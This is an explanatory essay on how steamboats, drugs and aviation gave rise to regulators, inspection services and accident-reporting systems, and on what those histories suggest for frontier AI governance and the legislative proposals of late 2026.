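# How past technologies produced new institutions and democratic mechanisms, and what carries over to advanced AI

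## What counts as an institutional response to a new technology?

New technologies often bring harms and shifts of power that existing law does not cover, and societies have often responded by building institutions. An institution here is a body or set of rules that outlives the people who made it, such as an inspectorate, a court, a code or a voting procedure. In the nineteenth century the United States put inspectors aboard steamboats and created commissions to regulate railways, while Britain sent inspectors into its textile mills. In the twentieth, governments barred drug companies from selling a new medicine until officials had accepted evidence about it, and states agreed to international inspection of nuclear material. In late 2026 governments, companies and voters are arguing over what institutions to build for artificial intelligence (AI), and some of their proposals copy an older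 institution outright.

An institutional response must be lasting, so a policy such as an executive order doesn't count, even if it does good while it is in force. For example, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI oversight in 2023, and President Donald Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

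### Four kinds of response

A regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce rules for an industry. The steamboat inspectors are an early example from the United States. Some regulators inspect equipment already in use. Others require pre-market approval, meaning nobody may sell a product until the regulator has accepted evidence about it.

A legislature that wants to regulate a new technology can create an agency or give the job to an existing one. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, writing in the magazine Persuasion in mid-2026, thinks the second approach worked badly for American trucking. Congress had trucks regulated by the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was designed for railways, and the economics of trucking are very different. Aviation got its own agencies, and Fukuyama suspects AI will need one too.

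The lawsuit is an older alternative to the regulator. In *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2003) offer a model of why courts were not enough, in which a rich enough party can spend money to subvert justice. In their model, courts are more vulnerable to this than regulators, especially where wealth and political power are very unequal, so the American turn to regulation after the age of the robber barons looks like a sensible response. Regulators can also be subverted through capture, in which they come to serve the industry they oversee.

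Self-regulation and professional norms both leave enforcement to the trade itself. An industry may fund and staff a body that makes rules for its own members, or an occupation may enforce a standard of conduct through training, licensing and reputation. In the 1970s, for instance, molecular biologists held off on certain gene-splicing experiments while experts assessed the dangers. The line between these arrangements and public regulation is blurry. *Discovering Patterns in Regulatory History* describes the New Deal of the 1930s as a period in which American industries regulated themselves under government supervision. It matters a great deal whether self-regulation has a government backstop, meaning a public authority that can step in when it fails.

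Social protection changes who pays for the harm a technology causes, without regulating the technology itself. The standard example is workers' compensation, which pays people injured on the job and was eventually adopted by every American state.

Democratic mechanisms are procedures that give citizens a say in public decisions, such as a wider right to vote, a referendum, a public comment period or a citizens' panel. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures in November 2026 to restrict data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Ballot measures are much older than data centres, so this was a new use of an existing institution. Technology may have had less to do with the invention of such procedures than with new uses of them.

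The design of a technology is a borderline case. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that a technology's architecture itself regulates behaviour, through design choices that legislators may not notice. That seems right, but a company can usually reverse a design choice whenever it likes. Design becomes part of an institution once somebody outside the design team can hold the company to it.

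### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of why technology is difficult to control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase from his book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

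Car exhaust illustrates both halves of Collingridge's dilemma. Scientists traced Los Angeles smog to car emissions only in the 1950s, when millions of people already owned cars. In the meantime, other technologies, investments and habits come to depend on the new technology, which Collingridge calls entrenchment. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and to go to particular people, who will defend them politically, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across everyone.

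*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies three assumptions in the dilemma: that a technology has an early stage and a late one, that its consequences become known only in the late stage, and that the power to steer it exists only in the early stage. The paper also points out that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Two people who both accept the dilemma can therefore disagree completely about which stage a technology has reached.

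*Social Control of Technological Risks* also describes cases where these assumptions failed. Sometimes a new technology does harm by a known mechanism, as when a new factory process emits a familiar pollutant. Such harms are fairly easy to understand, and most of the environmental successes of recent decades dealt with harms of this kind, though regulators usually stepped in after the pollution had spread. In other cases, knowledge remains poor but control is unusually strong. The dangers of nuclear power and civil aviation are concentrated in a limited number of standardised systems run by competent organisations, and almost nobody opposes strict safety rules for them in principle.

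Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest example of his dilemma. The article counts nuclear power's operating safety as a success because the one large American reactor accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, has a projected death toll of zero. It also concedes that a few decades without a catastrophe may be too short a time to judge the risk of rare ones, and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain unresolved problems.

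So history refutes the strongest version of the dilemma, that control is never possible, but not a milder one. According to the same article, the dilemma is most severe when harms work by a newly discovered mechanism, when they depend on how people choose to use a technology, and when a technology is so loosely defined that one name covers many different activities. The article puts artificial intelligence in the last group, alongside nanotechnology and synthetic biology. It predates today's language models, but the description still fits. A chatbot, a hacking tool and a system for designing proteins may all be called "AI", so a rule written for "AI" as a whole is likely to cover too much or too little.

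Collingridge devoted much of his book to answering his own dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that writers constantly cite the dilemma and seldom engage with his answers. He wanted decisions that people could correct later, so he recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring designs that tolerate mistakes, managing entrenchment before it sets in, and making experts less dogmatic. On this view, many small units are better than a few huge ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. Liebert and Schmidt object that anyone who applied these criteria strictly might develop no new technologies at all. The objection is fair against the strict version, but one can prefer the more correctable of two designs without requiring either to be perfectly correctable.

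### The pacing problem

The second standard statement is that technology changes faster than the law. Legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to write a rule, and courts take years to decide a case. Scholars call the resulting gap the pacing problem. It leaves some activities under rules written for an earlier technology and others under no rules.

The slowness of legislatures is a separate problem from Collingridge's dilemma, though people often confuse the two. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would still face the dilemma, because it would not know what to forbid. A legislature can also understand the harm well and still take a decade to act. Research and testing help with ignorance, while delegated powers and standing agencies help with slowness.

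Scholars disagree about how deep the problem goes. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that legislation and regulation may be structurally incapable of catching up, because in fields such as AI and cybersecurity technology changes the problem that a law is meant to solve. This goes well beyond saying that law is slow, and it looks overstated as a general claim, since clean-air rules did catch up with cars, though late. It is more plausible where the problem keeps changing. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses examined one popular remedy, "technology-neutral" drafting, which avoids naming any particular device, and found that it may treat existing technologies properly and still fail when technology changes. In her view, the wider legal system has to provide the remedy by continuing to adjust as technology evolves. Fukuyama likewise expects technical change to overtake any detailed AI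 rules that Congress writes into statute almost at once, which leaves the difficult question of how much discretion to give a regulator instead.

Congress's record on AI illustrates the slowness, whatever its cause. Senate Democrats formed a working group in 2023, and it reported in 2024. In November 2026, according to WFTV, Senator John Hickenlooper was still lamenting "a perception that we haven't done anything". Comparison with the older cases can show whether three years is long by historical standards.

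Institutional responses may also come less evenly over time than either statement implies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work comparing nuclear technology with AI, reports that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically possible, though most of them fail.

### What might drive a response

Neither difficulty explains why institutions appear when they do. Six explanations recur, and each is a candidate for the historical cases to test.

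Disasters are the most familiar trigger for institutional responses. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible disaster that puts a problem on the political agenda. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some change agendas, and eventually policy, while others do not. The fact that a law followed soon after a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the disaster caused it.

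Organised interests are groups with a stake in the outcome and the means to press their case, such as unions, farmers or consumer leagues. Industry's own demand for rules is a separate category because it is more surprising. A firm may want regulation because it will burden a competitor more, or because customers who cannot tell good products from bad have stopped buying both. Expert reformers are another possible category. Hovenkamp (2023) writes that the marks of the modern progressive state include the belief that the best available science should guide policy and a heavy reliance on government agencies to make that policy.

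More than one of these explanations can apply to the same law. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, by Law and Libecap, finds that several applied to the American food and drug law of 1906. Some producers wanted an advantage over their competitors, and reformers wanted to reduce uncertainty about the quality of food and medicines. Muckraking, or investigative, journalists and their allies in the bureaucracy did much to determine when the law passed. None of these groups could shape the enforcing agency or the legal setting it worked in. They did not benefit in the ways they had expected, so knowing who pushed for a law is not enough to establish whom it served.

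Fear of unrest is a possible explanation mainly for labour law and the extension of the vote. On this account, rulers grant protection or votes to prevent strikes, riots or revolution. The explanation needs evidence that the people in power felt threatened, since there is nearly always unrest somewhere.

Rivalry between states can be an argument for or against regulating AI. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* notes that critics of strict AI rules warn that slowing down would weaken American competitiveness. Fukuyama uses the rivalry with China to argue for regulation, pointing out that China is itself moving towards it.

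### Frontier AI in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In late 2026 these are large models from a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They can write software, find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, and act as "agents" that carry out tasks on their own. In April Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to a handful of organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Senator Mark Warner later told a Senate committee, citing the head of the National Security Agency, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Fukuyama, who quotes Warner, adds that experts have since qualified such descriptions. Fukuyama's larger point is that advocates of regulation, who had struggled to name a definite harm, now had one. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and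 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But President Trump can still veto legislation, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Neither side can settle the matter alone, so the choice of institutional model is open.

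The institutional responses now on offer for AI cover most of the range. Six companies have signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). This is self-regulation, with no evident means of enforcement if the companies fail to comply. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year (Channel NewsAsia, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

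The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would combine independent audits with a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A rival bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until the department had its staff and rules in place. Representative Pramila Jayapal would license AI companies through charters modelled on the oversight of national banks (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Senator Warner has proposed a fund for retraining workers, which is a form of social protection. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono sees the threat of a veto as a chance to pass light rules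 that address the core concerns without sacrificing innovation.

### The choice of cases

People look to past technologies for lessons because a new one has little record of its own. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends this practice by noting that economists, lawyers and public health researchers routinely compare cases to find lessons that generalise. The report draws its own lessons from internet governance, consumer products and energy. It is harder to judge whether a given lesson fits AI, and doing so requires separate tests.

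Most of the cases that follow are ones that writers on technology policy often discuss: steamboats, railways, factories, medicines, atomic energy and genetic engineering. They lean towards the United States and are far from a random sample. Lists of this kind over-represent famous successes, because an agency that survives leaves archives and former officials who write its history, while a technology that nobody governed may leave no institution to study. This bias makes institutions look more successful than they are, and it also distorts the search for causes. Someone who studies only regulators founded after explosions will conclude that explosions lead to regulators. The cases therefore also include regulators that failed and technologies that never got one, but the share of successes among them is still not an estimate of how often such responses succeed.

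## How did the first American safety regulator arise, and did it work?

Robert Fulton opened the first commercially successful steamboat service in 1807, between New York City and Albany. Within two decades, steamboats carried much of the trade on the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, which Americans called the western rivers. Steamboat boilers often exploded, and Congress passed safety laws in 1838 and 1852. Economists have since reconstructed enough of the traffic to test whether either law worked.

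Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, explain how steamboat boilers usually burst. A western boiler was an iron cylinder with a fire at one end and flues, or pipes carrying hot gas, running through the water inside. On most boats the main engine drove the pump that refilled the boiler, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did, but engineers kept the fire going to save time on departure. The water level fell, the fire weakened the exposed iron, and the boiler burst, usually at or near a dock. Boatmen knew that low water was associated with explosions, but not why.

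### From the Aetna to the Moselle

In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House considered a bill to investigate banning high-pressure boilers, but did not pass it because of other business. A ban might well have missed the larger source of injuries. According to Langlois and colleagues, explosions of low-pressure boilers had injured more people up to 1832 than those of high-pressure boilers.

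Congress had the legal power to regulate steamboats. In 1824 the Supreme Court ruled against New York's steamboat monopoly in *Gibbons v. Ogden*, and from then on lawyers accepted that the power over interstate commerce included navigation. Alabama, Louisiana and Kentucky passed their own steamboat laws before 1838. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw (2008) reports that these did little, partly because most boats crossed state lines. A federal court later refused to apply Louisiana's rules to a boat running between New Orleans and Pittsburgh.

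The steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830 and killed about 60 people. The House told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Owners and captains gave him little cooperation, but he paid the Franklin Institute, a young Philadelphia society for applied science, to study boilers. Historians consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, ran careful experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry.

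Bache's team disproved several popular theories. They showed that water in an overheated boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, although many people thought it did and that the hydrogen then exploded. They also found that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure, and that injecting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure instead of raising it. They advised on water gauges, the quality of iron and fusible alloys, metals that melt at a chosen temperature and let steam escape.

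Congress began drafting a law before the results were in. In 1832 a House committee proposed that inspectors test every boiler at least every three months, at three times its permitted pressure, and that engineers keep the pump running at stops. But the committee doubted that Congress knew enough to regulate steamboats, and nobody championed the bill. President Andrew Jackson asked for legislation in 1833. The writer Mike Konczal notes that Jackson wanted criminal penalties for negligent carriers. Jackson's successor, Martin Van Buren, repeated the request, and the Senate passed a bill early in 1838.

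That April the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the death toll at 151. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* estimates that more than 300 passengers were aboard and 117 survived, which implies more than 180 deaths. The House then acted quickly, and the first federal safety regulation became law on 7 July.

### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

The U.S. Congress's *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* relied on occasional inspectors and the threat of punishment. For passenger boats, Congress replaced this arrangement with a standing corps of inspectors on 30 August 1852.

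| | Act of 1838 | Act of 1852 |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels covered | Steam vessels carrying goods or passengers | Passenger steamers, but not ferries, tugs, towing-boats or small canal steamers |
| Who appointed inspectors | A federal district judge, when an owner or captain applied | The customs collector, district judge and supervising inspector together, with Treasury approval; the President appointed the nine supervisors with the Senate's advice |
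| Who paid inspectors | The owner, $5 for each inspection | The Treasury, $200 to $2,000 a year depending on the district |
| Boiler inspection | A "thorough examination" every six months, with no test specified | A pressure test before first use and every year, plus checks on valves, gauges, water supply and iron |
| Crew licences | None, though owners had to employ skilled engineers | Yearly licences for engineers and pilots, which inspectors could revoke |
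| Main penalties | $500 for running without a licence; up to ten years' hard labour for causing a death by negligence | The same $500; up to 18 months' prison for tampering with a safety valve, or if low water caused an explosion; up to six months for an inspector who knowingly certified falsely |

Historians generally judge the Act of 1838 weak, and its clauses show why. Inspectors' only pay came from the owners of the boats they inspected. The Act set no standard for a sound boiler, and a boiler's exterior reveals little about its strength. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent. The main operating rule for boilers required crews to open the safety valve at every stop, which kept the pressure down but did not replace the lost water. The failed bill of 1832 would have required crews to replace it.

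The Act otherwise relied on the courts. It treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise, which should have made lawsuits easy to win. But few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing. Mashaw points out that no agency existed to enforce the Act or make its vague standards specific.

The Act of 1852 relied mainly on the hydrostatic test, in which inspectors fill a boiler with water and pump up the pressure. Water stores little energy under pressure, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks without blowing up. The Act set a maximum working pressure of 110 pounds per square inch for a new high-pressure boiler of standard size and required inspectors to test it at 165, one and a half times as much. It also required boilers to have an adequate supply of water whether or not the boat was moving.

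Other clauses dealt with the inspectors' incentives. An owner whose boat failed inspection could not take it to another board until the defects were fixed. An inspector who accepted any unofficial fee lost the job and could go to prison. Section 31 charged owners $20 to $35 a year according to tonnage, but the money went to the Treasury, so an inspector's income no longer depended on pleasing the owner. Langlois and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the government took over the cost of inspection from the owners.

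The hydrostatic test had already appeared in the bill of 1832. In 1843 the U.S. Congress ordered a board of experts to report on whether it was the best way to test boilers. A bill in the next Congress, reproduced in the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, would have had an inspector, chosen every year from among qualified engineers, carry out the test. The Act came twenty years after a committee drafted the test and forty-five years after Fulton's first service, a delay that ignorance about boilers only partly explains.

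### Did a failing market need a regulator?

The historian John G. Burke gave the classic account in 1966. He argued that an unregulated industry had failed, and that public anger and the efforts of scientifically informed people then overcame a belief that "the enlightened self-interest of an entrepreneur sufficed to guarantee public safety". In his account, each law improved on what came before.

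Mashaw finds little sign, in the debates over either Act, of the serious constitutional objections that Burke portrayed Congress as overcoming. In his letter to Congress, for example, Ingham complained that owners would not cooperate, but he did not write, as Burke claimed he did, that they denied the government's right to interfere.

Langlois and colleagues instead challenge the premise that the market was failing. Burke and earlier historians had counted explosions and deaths but had no measure of traffic. In a doctoral dissertation, Denault used authoritative directories of steamboats and their losses to correct these counts, which came from newspapers and government reports. Denault also updated earlier economists' estimates of the total miles that passengers and crew had travelled on the western rivers. Dividing deaths by this total gives the risk of death per mile travelled.

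Between 1837 and 1848, the risk of death per mile travelled by boat fell by almost two-thirds, but the number of deaths stayed the same because people travelled much more. In 1837 passengers travelled 354.6 million miles and crews 197.2 million, for a total of 551.8 million person-miles. The death rate was 0.234 per million person-miles, which works out to 129 deaths. In 1848 the total was 1,529.2 million person-miles and the rate was 0.084, which again works out to 129 deaths. Judged by the number of deaths alone, the federal law would seem to have achieved nothing over those eleven years.

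Both measures are useful. Deaths per mile show whether travel is getting safer, while total deaths show how much harm remains to prevent. Multiplying the study's yearly rates by its traffic figures gives both for longer periods:

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1832–38 | 61 | 723 | 103 | 21.7 | 257 |
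| 1839–45 | 61 | 450 | 64 | 10.4 | 77 |
| 1846–52 | 90 | 1,107 | 158 | 8.2 | 101 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 72 | 2.3 | 28 |

Explosions per mile fell from each period to the next, which fits the view of Langlois and colleagues that boilers were already getting safer. But deaths per mile rose by about 30 percent between 1839–45 and 1846–52, because the average explosion killed about 12 people instead of 7. Boats had grown larger and more crowded, which probably explains much of the increase. The Congress that passed the Act of 1852 was therefore responding to a real increase in the danger to travellers, as well as to more traffic, which counts in Burke's favour.

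Langlois and colleagues also find that, for most of the twentieth century, the death rate for cars was of the same order of magnitude as the rate for steamboats. This comparison makes steamboats look safer than they were. The car figures, which are per vehicle-mile, count all road deaths, but the steamboat figures leave out deaths from fires and from boats that sank after hitting submerged trees.

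### Estimating the effect of each Act

A fall in explosions after a law may only continue an older trend, so Langlois and colleagues used a regression to separate the two. Their main model is

$$\ln(y) = a + b\,t + c\ln(\text{age}) + d\ln(\text{load}) + g\,R$$

where *y* is explosions (or deaths) per million person-miles, *t* is time in years, *age* is the average age of the fleet, a stand-in for the age of its boilers, and *load* is the average number of people aboard, a stand-in for crowding. *R* is 1 in the years 1853 to 1860 and 0 before, so *g* measures any shift that the trend and the other variables do not explain. The t-statistics in brackets divide each estimate by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are conventionally significant.

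| | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Time (*b*) | −0.176 (−4.07) | −0.190 (−2.30) |
| Age of fleet (*c*) | 1.747 (1.22) | 3.52 (1.29) |
| Crowding (*d*) | 4.129 (2.21) | 5.848 (1.64) |
| Act of 1852 (*g*) | −1.049 (−3.37) | −1.755 (−2.96) |

Because the model uses logarithms, the coefficient of −1.049 means that explosions per mile were about 65 percent lower after 1852 than the other variables predict. Deaths were about 83 percent lower. A second model, suited to counts of rare events, also gave a significant negative effect for both.

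Langlois and colleagues then tested other dates for a possible break in the explosions series. Breaks in 1848 and 1850 were not significant, while breaks in 1854 and 1856 were significant, but less strongly than the one in 1852. One would expect this pattern if something important changed at about the time the Act took effect.

They also tested whether the whole relationship differed before and after the Act, and reported a test statistic of 5.31 against a critical value of 2.71. This calculation seems to contain a sign error, since the paper's own inputs give about 3.9. That is still above the critical value, so the conclusion still holds.

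Finally, they projected the earlier trend forward to estimate what would have happened without the Act. With their traffic figures, the projection implies about 131 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that happened. Actual explosions per mile were 77 percent below the projection in 1853, but only 42 percent below it in 1860. If the old trend would have continued, the Act brought forward some safety improvements that owners and engineers would eventually have made anyway, and prevented dozens of explosions in the meantime.

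For the Act of 1838, the same method never found a significant effect, and the paper does not print the estimates. This is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds, because with only about nine explosions a year a regression could easily miss a moderate effect. Explosions per mile did halve between 1832–38 and 1839–45, but two other developments could also explain the fall. The standard western engine reached its mature form at the end of the 1830s, and the Franklin Institute had just finished its research. The early data are also questionable, since the traffic entered for 1830 is identical to that for 1828, although the fleet's tonnage had grown by more than a quarter.

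### Inspection, research and experience

New equipment could also explain the drop after 1852. In the years just before the Act, many boats acquired a "doctor", a pump that could refill the boiler while the boat was stopped. Clear glass water gauges became practical in about 1850. The regression has no variable for either, so its estimate of the Act's effect may include some of theirs. But the Act required gauges and a constant supply of water, and it probably pushed slower owners to buy the equipment. Inventors took out about 30 patents for steam gauges in the 1850s, after almost none before. Yearly totals cannot separate the effect of the law from the effect of the equipment it required.

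*Not Originally Intended*, a critical Claremont Review of Books review of a later book by Mashaw, argues that inspection probably did little. Owners already had strong reasons to prevent explosions, in its view, and lacked only the knowledge of how to do it. It concludes that the government's useful contribution was research. It also notes that American highway deaths per mile fell at about the same rate before and after the country got a road safety agency. Steamboats don't fit that pattern, because explosions fell well below their earlier trend. The review is also wrong that the inspectors dealt only with boilers and ignored the operators. The Act of 1852 required them to examine engineers and pilots, and to check hulls, fire pumps and lifeboats.

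Langlois and colleagues likewise suggest that federal research may have mattered more than federal rules, but their model does not test this. The Franklin Institute published its report in its own journal and printed only 500 separate copies, so the report reached few boatmen. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents, Edmund Burke, issued 10,000 copies of a report that quoted it at length. Langlois and colleagues call that year arguably a watershed in public understanding. Their regression shows no significant break in 1850, but knowledge that spread slowly would not produce a sharp break.

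Research and regulation also complemented each other. The Institute had advised on gauges, fusible alloys and the quality of iron, and the Act of 1852 set rules on all three. After surveying the available safety devices, the Commissioner told the Senate that none was foolproof and that the remedy lay elsewhere.

The evidence for private learning is also good. Explosions per mile fell by more than 60 percent between 1832–38 and 1846–52, when inspectors had no standard test and few victims sued. Louis Hunter, the leading historian of the western steamboat, credited anonymous craftsmen who machined shafts more precisely and made boilers quicker to clean. Langlois and colleagues add that a boat with fewer owners had more reason to supervise its crew. Having fewer owners can explain only the later gains, because the share of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 to 32 percent in the 1830s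 before falling to 14 percent by 1860.

This kind of learning did less to improve the skill of engineers, some of whom had trained for only three months. An owner who paid for a better engineer could lose business to a rival who hired a cheaper one. This may be why many owners supported compulsory licences, which set the same minimum standard for everyone.

### The Steamboat Inspection Service

Enforcement was uneven at first. In 1853 Scientific American complained in *Steamboat Inspectors* that most boats in its district still did not meet the new requirements and that the inspectors had been too easy on owners. The inspectors said they were short of staff. The magazine also reported that the chief inspector, Charles Copeland, replied that the Act exempted many vessels. Freight boats, ferries and tugs stayed under the 1838 rules, while boilers on land were left largely to their owners and,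 later, to insurers and engineering societies.

The worst disaster came under the new system, in 1865, when a boiler on the *Sultana* exploded upriver from Memphis. The explosion and fire killed more than 1,500 of the 2,300 people aboard, more than died in all the western boiler explosions from 1846 to 1852. According to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, inspectors had certified the boat for 376 passengers.

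In 1871 Congress extended the rules to all steam vessels, put the inspectors under a national head and formally named them the Steamboat Inspection Service. Captains and chief mates now needed licences too, according to *Officers Licenses*, a guide to records at the University of Missouri–St. Louis. In 1874 a Senate committee cited the Acts of 1838 and 1852 as proof that Congress could regulate interstate transport. Its report began the legislative process that led to the Interstate Commerce Commission.

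## Does it take a disaster to create a regulator?

The explosion of the *Moselle* got a steamboat law through the House in 1838, but Congress had been drafting one since 1832. Many scholars explain the origin of regulators more simply. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) discusses their explanation as the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, the public protests, and politicians pass a law. It competes with capture theory, which holds that industries obtain the regulation they want. American drug and aviation law are good tests of the tragedy narrative because we can compare what reformers proposed before each disaster with what Congress passed after it.

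### The drug laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not follow a mass poisoning. Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about Chicago's meatpackers, increased support for it, and Law and Libecap credit muckraking journalists with much of its timing. The Act punished sellers of adulterated or mislabelled drugs but did not require approval before a new drug went on the market, as The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* points out. Congress had already required producers of vaccines and antitoxins to obtain federal licences in 1902, after a contaminated antitoxin killed 13 children in St. Louis in 1901.

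By 1933 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the Act of 1906, wanted a stronger law. *Part II*, a page from the FDA's own history, lists the agency's requests, including food standards, factory inspections, a ban on false therapeutic claims, and authority over cosmetics and medical devices. Officials assembled an exhibit of harmful products that were legal to sell, which a reporter named the American Chamber of Horrors. It included Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman, and Radithor, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users. The bill for a stronger law still sat in Congress for five years.

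In 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company in Tennessee, made a liquid form of the new drug sulfanilamide by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous relative of antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to certify AI models much as the United States certifies aircraft, recounts that the company checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed 71 adults and 34 children. The FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining stock, but it had legal grounds to seize it only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

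That November the Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, reported on the deaths to Congress and recommended that the government license new drugs. Congress then added a rule requiring manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938.

The 1962 amendments began with a complaint about prices. Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry in 1959, before the public had heard of thalidomide. According to *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), the hearings' main theme was that companies patented minor variants of existing drugs and promoted them with exaggerated claims, and that doctors were not sceptical enough, partly because they did not pay for the drugs themselves. Kefauver wanted the FDA to judge drugs on effectiveness as well as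 safety.

His bill was in trouble by the summer of 1962, when Americans learned that thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of severe birth defects, mainly in Europe. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 law because a medical officer, Frances Kelsey, would not approve it. But the company had given the drug to American doctors for experimental use, which the law barely regulated. *Certified Safe* counts 17 affected births in the United States. Congress passed the amendments that October.

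| | Proposed before the disaster | Added after the disaster | Proposed but left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of 1938 | Food standards, factory inspections, a ban on false therapeutic claims, authority over cosmetics and devices | Evidence of safety before sale | FDA control of drug advertising, which went to another agency |
| Amendments of 1962 | Evidence that a drug works | Stronger FDA control over trials on patients | Limits on drug patents, meant to lower prices |

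The elixir deaths therefore changed what the 1938 Act required, while thalidomide mainly helped to pass a bill about a different problem. The bill's test of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. The 1962 amendments also made companies wait for the FDA's decision before selling a drug, whereas under the 1938 Act they could start selling if the FDA did not object within, at most, 180 days.

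### Aviation law in 1926 and 1958

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 required the Department of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft, write traffic rules and maintain navigation aids. Crashes were common in the 1920s, but no single crash prompted the Act. Aviation industry leaders had asked for it because they thought commercial flying could not grow until the public trusted it, and that only the federal government could set safety standards the public would trust.

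The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 fits the tragedy narrative better. On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were in uncontrolled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid one another. The government already knew of the danger, and a few months earlier President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed an adviser, Edward Curtis, to study the crowded airways. After the collision, Congress paid for more radar and more controllers, and in 1957 it created a temporary board to modernise the airways, but it left the existing agency in place. Then, in April and May 1958, two collisions between airliners and military jets killed another 61 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill the day after the second collision, and Eisenhower signed it in August. The act created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA),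 and gave it control of the airspace that civil and military aircraft shared.

So the Act of 1926 is a clear case of a regulator created without a disaster, but it is weaker evidence about rules that an industry opposes. Aviation companies wanted federal certificates because they expected certification to attract passengers, whereas drug companies fought Kefauver's bill. A disaster may be necessary mainly when an organised industry is blocking a law.

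### Investigating accidents and near misses

Since then, aviation has developed institutions that turn accidents into rules without a new Act of Congress each time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and recommends changes. It cannot impose them, but the FAA must reply to each recommendation. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975. This matters because investigators may have to blame the FAA, which writes the safety rules and runs air traffic control. Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less reason to fear that speaking candidly will cost them money.

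The confidential reporting system came out of one crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the scheme in 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send NASA an account of an incident, and its analysts remove the names, look for patterns and alert the FAA and the airlines. People who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. American nuclear operators began sharing incident reports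 after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

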